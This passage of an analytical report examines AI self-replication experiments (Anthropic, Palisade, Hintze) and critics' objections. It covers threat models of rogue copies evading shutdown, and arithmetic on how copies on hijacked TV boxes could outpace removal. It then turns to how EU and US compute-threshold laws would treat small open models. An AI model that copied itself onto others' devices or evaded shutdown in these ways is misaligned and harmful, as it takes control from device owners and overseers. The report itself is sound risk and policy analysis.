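The environment was also easy. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the researchers removed some of the security steps. Each machine had a debugging port that accepted commands without a login. Saxton notes that the researchers call the results an upper bound for this reason. This step was harder for the Palisade agents, which had to find and exploit a weakness before they could log in.

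More importantly, the worm depended on a model that it didn't copy to new machines. GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and made the decisions, while the worm installed copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from 2024. Those copies showed that inference worked on the new machines, but they didn't direct the next step. Switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the worm. The Toronto team's main runs had the same weakness.

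The installed model, Llama 3.1 8B, would also not have fitted on the hardware from the first experiment, because its weights take 4 GB at 4 bits, which is all the memory of one television box. A worm on real boxes would therefore need a smaller model or several boxes per copy. If it used several boxes, it would have to split the model up by itself, as the researchers did by hand for Gemma. Zhou and Freeman do not claim to have joined these pieces together. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

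### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models (up to 30 billion parameters) keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026. They say replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

The prediction extends the past improvement of small open-weight models, much like the extrapolations from Epoch AI's capability lag. Because it is for less than three months ahead, an error in the rate of progress would not change the date much. If small models improved at half the historical rate after October, they would reach GLM-5.2's level around March 2027.

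A bigger uncertainty is whether general progress carries over to this task. Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched much larger open models on a general index but did very badly on the harder version of a terminal test, which is closer to a worm's task. A small model could therefore match GLM-5.2 on average and still fail to spread through the eight machines.

Small models already manage many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. To complete seven installations without a failure in 80% of trials, a model would need to succeed at each one about 97% of the time. At the 84% that Qwen3.5-9B reached with the help of notes, it would complete all seven in about 30% of trials, and at its original 45%, in fewer than one in 200. These figures are rough, because a worm can retry a failed installation and the eight simulated machines were more alike than the nine types of hardware. They still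 show why a model can look close to succeeding at each step and be far from completing the whole task.

The forecast is also more plausible because a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters had already completed the whole cycle before Anthropic published its study. In May, Palisade's copy of Qwen3.6-27B broke into three servers in a row and installed itself on each, though those machines had data-centre GPUs. Small models have yet to do the same on weaker, less familiar hardware such as household devices, but the 9B model's results suggest that they realistically could. I think the forecast is reasonable for a small model completing a test like Anthropic's, but much less certain for a worm surviving on real television boxes, where even a capable model would run at a fraction of a token per second.

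### Objections to the study

The best-known critic is Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ. Nolan quotes his complaint that "The experiment was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline suggested. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, that the instructions explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication.

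The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a system that needs GLM-5.2 on a separate server does not replicate "without access to a datacenter", as the study's title puts it. The title says only that models "may be capable" of this, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no complete replicator. But a reader who saw only the headline and the result for eight machines could easily think they had one.

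Kimwolf infected over two million devices, so attackers can evidently get into cheap boxes in large numbers without a language model. The missing login therefore matters less than it seems to, and it was reasonable to skip that step and study the next one, as long as nobody treats the result as a success rate against protected devices. It is also unclear how much risk the model adds, because a criminal could run a conventional botnet and consult a model on a rented server, which would be faster than running one on the boxes. Running the model on the boxes is mainly useful to someone who wants the worm to keep adapting after every outside server has gone, or to a model acting for itself.

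The explicit instruction to spread is a problem only if readers take the study as evidence of propensity instead of capability, though the word "rogue" makes that reading more likely.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has reason to stress the dangers of freely available ones, while Kurtzer's business depends on open-source software. Neither interest affects the measurements, and the two sides disagree more about how much to infer from the experiments than about what happened in them.

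### Replication by teaching a successor

All of these experiments copied a file of weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) examined other ways a model could reproduce, to find out whether language models could evolve by natural selection. Evolution requires differences that offspring inherit. Exact copies of a weight file don't differ, so by this reasoning a model that spreads by copying itself perfectly cannot evolve.

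In one alternative, a model writes out a "genome", a short program that builds and trains a new model. The new model learns to repeat the program's text, so it can produce a successor in the same way, and any copying mistakes act as mutations. Hintze's first genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network of about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the others could reproduce. Hintze then started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier. Over 16 generations, selection raised the share of exact copies from 5.5% to 92%.

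These tiny models could do little except reproduce. To pass on general knowledge, a parent model has to generate text for its child to train on, a form of distillation. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The child learned the genome almost exactly but acquired only part of the parent's knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens and days of GPU time. Hintze considers this kind of replication currently infeasible for large models, both technically and economically.

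A worm on household devices has no practical reason to teach a successor when it can copy a file, because copying is far faster. The weights of a 0.6B model take up 1.2 GB at 16 bits, and a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer them in about a minute and a half. Generating a billion tokens for teaching would take more than a year, even at 26 tokens per second, which is twice the speed of the 1B model on Saxton's computer.

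The debugging notes in Anthropic's experiment let copies change with less computation than retraining, because the weights stay the same. Each agent can pass on what it has learned, and copies with more useful notes would presumably spread faster. Hintze discusses, but did not test, a related method in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on text that it inherits and alters.

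Hintze also asked other models to write a working genome, which provides some later evidence on small models' abilities. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B). None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally in 4-bit form succeeded, and Hintze infers that no model small enough to run at home can yet write its own replicator. That conclusion is too broad, because most of the 18 had no more than 8 billion parameters, and both of the successful open-weight models would fit on a gaming card at 4 bits. The newer Qwen3.8 27B failed where Qwen3.6 27B had succeeded, but each had only one conversation of up to five rounds, so chance could explain the difference. Writing a program that trains a tiny network is also quite different from installing a large model on an unfamiliar device, so these results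 are weak evidence for or against Anthropic's forecast.

Hintze is more reassuring than Anthropic about the danger of hidden copies. Hintze argues, but did not test, that large models are so expensive to store and run that the secret spread of a current one would be easy to detect. Hintze accepts that better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument applies much less to the models in Anthropic's study. Gemma 4 26B, split across 15 boxes at 4 bits, would take up less than 1 GB on each, no more than a television box might download while streaming a film. Sending that much data out to other people's devices would be more unusual, and 华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers suggest watching for such traffic.

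## Whether locally run models can be recalled or shut down

Noticing suspicious traffic would help only if someone could then remove the copies. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI agent obtains a model's weights, finds money and machines to run them, evades shutdown, and multiplies until nobody can remove every copy.

Air and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent could begin spreading to other machines. A person could release it on purpose, or it could start copying itself without being told to, which they expect to be harder. They argue that in both cases there would be "no single off switch" once the agent had left the machines it started on.

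### Where size changes the threat model

Getting the weights of a closed model takes a leak or a theft, while an open-weight model only has to be available for download. The money is a bigger obstacle. Kinniment and colleagues suggested freelance work and cybercrime as possible sources of income, and Pan and colleagues describe a loop, proposed by Google DeepMind and others, in which an agent earns money, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and then earns more. An agent that rents its hardware can keep this going only if:

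earnings per hour > GPUs per copy × rent per GPU per hour

With weights stored at 4 bits, a model with 5 trillion parameters needs 32 data-centre GPUs, while one with 27 billion needs one. A copy of the larger model therefore has to earn 32 times as much to cover its rent. It might manage that, because it can do better-paid work and 32 GPUs can serve many agents at once from a single set of weights. Either model's potential earnings are much less certain than its costs. A small model running on hijacked devices pays no rent, so it doesn't need this income, but it has to be good at hacking into them.

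*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an estimate that autonomous replication requires being able to complete tasks that would take a person weeks. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and a 35B model from February 2026 is roughly estimated at 50 minutes. Weeks may be the right standard for an agent that must support itself and outlast people trying to stop it. Copying alone evidently requires less, since Qwen3.6-27B installed itself on three easy targets in a row.

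Avoiding shutdown is a race between copying and removal. Suppose that a population of copies doubles every T days when nobody interferes, and that the average copy lasts L days before someone removes it. The population grows only if:

L > T ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × T

If copies on household devices doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove the average copy within 4.3 days to make the population shrink. If the population doubled every hour, close to the pace of Palisade's agents when they succeeded, defenders would have about 87 minutes. A model that runs slowly on cheap hardware therefore gives them much more time, but they might still be too slow. If removal took ten days on average, similar to the median time businesses take to detect an intrusion, the population on household devices would double about every five days.

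Grey and Segerie add that copies better at avoiding detection would survive and multiply, so the population would evolve to be harder to remove. As Hintze pointed out, exact copies of a weight file cannot evolve. The changes would therefore have to come from the agents' notes, their harness or further training.

Size also limits how many rogue copies of a model can run. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional offshoot of the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines about 100,000 rogue copies by November 2026 and a million by April 2027. It argues that a model with roughly human-level ability at many tasks probably could not exceed a few million copies, because each would need so much hardware. In the story, a cloud provider notices the model because several accounts are running extremely heavy workloads and paying in cryptocurrency. These numbers are one person's forecasts, and they have turned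 out to be too early, since Anthropic's researchers still had no complete replicator in their laboratory in October 2026. But the timeline is right that large models have fewer places where they can run undetected.

### Few large hosts or many small ones

The table compares three kinds of model using the memory rule. The transfer times assume a connection of one gigabit per second.

| | Closed frontier model | Large open-weight model | Small open-weight model |
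|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits | One of the largest open models | 27 billion parameters at 4 bits |
| Memory for weights | 2.5 TB | About 1 TB | 13.5 GB |
| Hardware per copy | 32 GPUs of 80 GB | 13 GPUs of 80 GB | One gaming card |
| Transfer time | 5.6 hours | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| Who can stop a copy | The developer or the data centre | Whoever controls the servers | The owner of each machine |

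A closed frontier model is the most capable of the three, but few hosts could run it, and its operator can switch it off. Small open-weight models can run on far more hosts, with no operator to shut them down, although each copy is less capable and runs very slowly on cheap devices.

An operator helps only if it notices something wrong. Lawfare, a site about national security law, describes a hacker who automated attacks with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by telling them that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. According to Lawfare, the hacker could now get as much automation from a locally hosted model such as Qwen 3.6. For routine hacking, then, it may not matter much that a small local model is weaker, and the operator of a large model may not use its ability to shut the model down.

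Large open-weight models are highly capable and have no operator. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to Opus 4.6's. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can run GLM-5.2 without a commercial provider.

### Released and stolen weights

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why governments would struggle to contain a sufficiently dangerous locally run model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs in a facility that is hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few GPUs.

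Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that would ban the largest training runs and move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a smaller, unmonitored cluster, because even frontier models are small enough to do so. If someone published or stole the model's weights, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using it.

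Recalling the weights would be just as hard. If a developer had shared them with only a few people, the authorities might be able to step in before the weights spread, but could not easily confirm that nobody had made another copy. After a public release, thousands of people may have the file, and a site such as Hugging Face can delete only its own copy. Doing so would also stop a worm from downloading the weights there, as Zhou and Freeman suggest one might.

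A developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted a model, even one it had never released. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and leaves behind many checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages. An employee or intruder might have taken a copy before any inspection began. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and rates both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

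The argument is mainly about future models. Barnett does not count existing systems as catastrophically dangerous, and the proposed agreement would let people keep running them. The term covers directly harmful systems, models that could substantially help someone build one, and models that someone could modify into either kind. A published model could therefore meet the definition later, once someone finds a way to improve it, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

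A model that nobody can remove may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. A worm made from one of today's small models would probably be a persistent nuisance that steals passwords and computing power.

If a replicating model were catastrophically dangerous, the remaining options would be drastic. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that explores using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, or trying to shut down the global internet. Both would do enormous damage and might not work, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses, and those are the buildings most likely to contain hardware for a large model.

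### Does a deployment have to be large to be dangerous?

Governments could choose to watch only large deployments, which are the easiest to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement. It focuses on "large-scale" development and deployment, defined as using thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, but acknowledges that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a much smaller scale.

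Baker and colleagues' threshold of "thousands" of chips would not cover someone running 31 copies of a model with 5 trillion parameters on 1,000 GPUs. Nor would it cover two million hijacked television boxes, which together have the computing power of perhaps 26 to 40 data-centre GPUs. The threshold is also defined by the best chips of the day, so it rises as chips improve. The computation needed to run any particular model stays the same, so a dangerous model would become easier to run below the threshold each year.

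Whether a small deployment could do serious harm depends on the type of harm. Flooding social networks with propaganda takes a great deal of output. But one copy of a sufficiently capable model might be enough to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the exploit can then spread in an ordinary worm that contains no model. The number of GPUs the attacker used then has little effect on the damage, which depends on how many machines have the flaw.

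*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional losses a year if frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. Forecasters' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed this ability was widely available. These estimates are highly uncertain, but a rule based on the scale of deployment would probably miss this kind of harm.

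Extending the checks to small deployments would be difficult because inspectors would have to examine small clusters and even people's home computers. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure a data centre's power use, but a small deployment's use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Whistleblower programmes are also less reliable when only a few people know about a deployment. There is also a case for leaving small users alone, since this limits how far governments can intrude.

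Two of their proposals might still work on small deployments of frontier models. Security features built into chips, or devices that intercept data passing between chips, could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only chips with the same protections could read them. This might contain a model that had never left its developer, but it would not affect unencrypted copies that people had already downloaded.

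### The takedown of a television-box botnet

Defenders can sometimes disable software on millions of scattered devices without reaching each one. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the malware secretly rented out owners' internet connections and committed advertising fraud. Google took legal action to shut down the domains and servers that the boxes' maker, Videostrong, used to control them. Experts involved expected the operation to also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems, including karaoke machines and healthcare devices.

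The XCPE botnet had a central point of control, which Google attacked. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the backdoor was part of the firmware, the basic software that comes with a device. Taking down a server does not remove the backdoor from the devices, but it does disrupt an ordinary botnet, because the devices can no longer receive new instructions or malware. A model that carried its own weights and planned its own next steps could continue without either.

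The same tactic would have worked against the Toronto and Anthropic worms in their main tests, though, because both relied on models running elsewhere. Even if the model can run by itself, criminals may need a similar link to the copies to collect money or choose targets, and defenders can look for that link. A worm with no owner, or whose owner only wanted it to spread, would not need such a link.

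Defenders can also reduce the number of machines available to infect. In the example where copies double every three days and last ten days on average, each copy makes about 2.3 new ones before someone removes it. If owners patched or disconnected 57% of the vulnerable machines, each copy would make slightly less than one, and the outbreak would shrink even if nobody got faster at finding copies. This assumes that copies choose targets at random and that one patch protects a machine. Against a worm like Toronto's, which can switch to another weakness, owners would have to protect more machines or disconnect them altogether. Disconnection works particularly well against a model split across several television boxes, because losing any one box stops the whole copy unless it has spares.

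Defenders usually have access to stronger models, too. GLM-5.2, which was new in June 2026, roughly matched the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Security teams could therefore have spent those months using a closed model of similar ability to find and fix flaws. They can also use open-weight models, which is one benefit of releasing them. But a head start protects only the machines someone maintains. A bank can patch its servers, but the owner of an XCPE box would have to rely on a patch from the company that installed the backdoor.

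## Laws that use compute or parameter counts as a trigger

Nobody can recall published weights, so safety duties do the most good before release. The EU, California and New York assign the heaviest duties mainly by how much compute a developer used to train a model. Lawmakers set these thresholds with the largest frontier models in mind, and nearly all small open-weight models fall below them.

### Estimating training compute

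A simple formula gives a good estimate for a dense language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the active parameters instead of the total.

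For a dense 27B model trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 27 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 operations

That is just under half the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. The table applies the same formula to other models, assuming 30 trillion training tokens for each.

| Model | Active parameters | Training compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
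|---|---|---|---|
| 35B mixture-of-experts | 3 billion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 556 trillion |
| 9B dense | 9 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 185 trillion |
| 27B dense | 27 billion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 62 trillion |
| Kimi K2, about 1 trillion in total | 32 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| 40B dense | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 42 trillion |

Kimi K2 has about 37 times as many parameters as the 27B model and needs a server instead of a gaming graphics card, but training it on the same data would take only a fifth more compute. A compute threshold is therefore a poor indicator of where a model can run.

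The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By this method, training the 27B model would take 1,000 H100 GPUs about 114 days at half their peak speed. The Commission accepts either method if the developer expects the estimate to be within 30% of the actual figure.

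### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. An introductory passage in the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission converted this into a training compute figure of 10^23 operations for models that generate language, or images or video from text. A parameter count would have worked badly, as the Commission's own examples show. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below that figure, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23, above it. The figure is only an indication, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

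Developers in this tier must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if they release the model free of charge under an open-source licence. The developer of a small open-weight model may therefore need only the copyright policy and the data summary, neither of which concerns what the model could do by itself.

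The second tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of July 2026, still has that figure, but the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

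A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Unless that argument succeeds, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials have been able since 2 August 2026 to demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and request that the developer withdraw or recall the model. A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that had already been downloaded.

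The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which begin with the number of parameters, the data and the training compute. None of the factors has a minimum. The Commission's answers to common questions add that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This power to designate is the only part of the Act that could place a small model in the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities.

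Fine-tuning by the original developer counts towards the model's total. If another company modifies the model, the Commission normally treats that company as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For the 27B example, that is 1.6 × 10^24 operations, or training on another 10 trillion tokens. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could in principle depart from the one-third figure, because the underlying criterion is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but it is unlikely to contact a person retraining a model at home.

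The rules on distillation are also lenient. A developer has to count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including any data it discarded, but not the compute used to train the larger parent model. Generating the data usually takes little compute, about two operations per active parameter per token. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the 4 billion tokens that Ho estimates for the DeepSeek-R1 distillations would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/30,000 of the EU threshold.

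The law is less clear when a developer shrinks its own model. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation and quantisation as reasons for defining a model broadly. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge concludes that a smaller version of a general-purpose model is still general-purpose. It is less certain whether the smaller version would also inherit the parent's systemic-risk status, because the guidelines leave the parent's compute out of the count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

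### The rescinded US order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the first rule to use a training-compute threshold. It also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. A 27B model could probably have met this definition, but a 9B model was too small to qualify, however dangerous it was.

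The parameter wording mattered less in practice, because the order set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a specialised model could be dangerous at a scale where a general one would be unremarkable. The order had no separate test for distilled models, and it addressed fine-tuning mainly through the phrase about easy modification.

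Companies above the threshold had to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so these requirements no longer apply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The law has no clause on distillation.

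The law sets two levels of duties. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks as well. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists further duties to send risk assessments to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers.

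New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. According to Davis Polk, it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Large developers must also file ownership details and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The federal government could challenge both laws, because a December 2025 executive order raised the possibility of suing states over AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

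An earlier version of the New York law would have covered some small models. The New York State Senate's original text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which counted a distilled model only if its compute cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Hochul signed in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's, has no distillation clause.

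The lost clause might not have covered many models. Fine-tuning a 32B model on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or around 430 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs less than $1,000. If the $5 million minimum applied to the distillation alone, a developer could have copied much of a frontier model's ability and stayed far below the minimum.

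New York counts fine-tuning as California does, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Someone who lightly modifies another company's model therefore probably does not qualify. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

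| Rule | Main trigger | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25, or designation | Counts; another company takes on duties above one third of the original compute | Parent's compute does not count; generating private data does |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Definition included easily modified models | No separate rule |
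| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Counts | No separate rule |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Counts | Original clause removed |

### The argument for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argue that regulators have nothing better to start with. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. The company that supplies the computers can check the figure without learning how the model works. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. More compute also generally produces a more capable model, so a developer that uses less to avoid the law will usually end up with a weaker one.

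*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI, makes much the same case. Heim co-wrote that article too, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support. Both propose using compute to choose which models to examine, and then using capability tests to determine what safeguards a model needs.

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, released only the year before. Llama had fewer parameters and also took less compute to train. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens,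 compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, but training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Llama took about a fifth as much.

As algorithms become more efficient, models below any fixed compute threshold can become more capable. If better algorithms double the value of each operation every eight months, the estimate that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used, then a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 4.9 × 10^24 in just under three years. The 27B model in the example could then have that capability at a twentieth of California's threshold. Distillation could make this possible sooner.

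Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. But it is hard to say whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold. The Commission would by now have had to lower the EU's threshold to about 4.4 × 10^23 to keep it at the level of capability it represented when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. That would cover every model in the first table, including the one with 3 billion active parameters. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold, such as evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless, or a growing burden on smaller firms.

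European governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A higher threshold would fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, but it would not help with dangers that depend on an absolute level of ability. For example, a model that can break into badly protected machines and copy itself keeps that ability when a better model comes out.

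Hooker also objects that much of a model's performance now comes from work done after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If this held for the 27B model, it would perform like one trained with 2.4 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold, while its actual total would hardly change.

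They still recommend counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. They gave that advice before reasoning models, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning, and the EU and both states were right to count that compute. None of the three counts the compute a user uses at inference, although reasoning doubles Qwen3.8-27B's score on the current Intelligence Index without changing its weights or legal status.

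Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that a first filter does not have to catch every dangerous model if new dangers appear in frontier models first. Officials who read the evaluations of those models would learn about a dangerous capability months before a small model acquired it. But the warning is useful only if officials can then act on the small model, and the American laws give them no way to do so because they place no obligations on its developer. Wrongly including a harmless model in the filter creates some paperwork for its developer, and later tests can correct the error. Wrongly excluding a dangerous model is more serious, because no law requires anyone to run the tests that would reveal the mistake.

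Other measures would track danger more closely, but Heim and Koessler point out that regulators can't test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. They suggest adding capability tests or the number of users as a second criterion. The EU's power to designate models already works somewhat like this, and several companies set their own capability thresholds.

### How many models the laws will cover

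Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that amount among large and small training runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
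|---|---|---|
| Public models in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

In the median forecast, the number of models above the EU line grows more than fivefold in under four years, and the number above the American line grows fortyfold. Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more models than the last. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU line within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the line.

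The number of models with legal duties could be quite different from the forecast. Some of the forecast models will never go on sale in Europe, and companies that substantially modify a model could add to the total. The forecast relies on an Epoch AI database of notable models, which misses many less prominent ones, so Kumar and Manning think their median is more likely to be too low than too high.

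They also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is much easier for a regulator to plan for, but small models would fall further below it every year. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, ten times the training compute of the 27B model.

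Small models may start to reach the present EU threshold anyway. A 40B dense model needs 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission's examples already include models trained on 36 trillion. If developers keep adding training data, the largest models that fit on a gaming card could soon enter the upper tier, unless the Commission raises the threshold first. Models of that size with few active parameters would stay far below it.

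### Would the laws have covered a model that copied itself?

The formula can be applied to Qwen3.6-27B, which spread across three machines in Palisade's experiment. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount it reported for its earlier Qwen3 models, the formula gives 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

| Rule | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose tier | Yes | Far above 10^23 |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | No | Below 10^25 |
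| EU, designation | Possibly | The Commission could act on autonomy and use of tools |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | No duty to report | About a seventeenth of 10^26 |
| California SB 53 | No | The same |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | The same |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | Probably not | Only if Alibaba had distilled it from a model above 10^26 |

A different estimate of the training data would change these answers only if it exceeded 62 trillion tokens. Private synthetic data would not easily change them, because Alibaba would have had to generate about 57 trillion tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 to make up the missing 4.2 × 10^24 operations.

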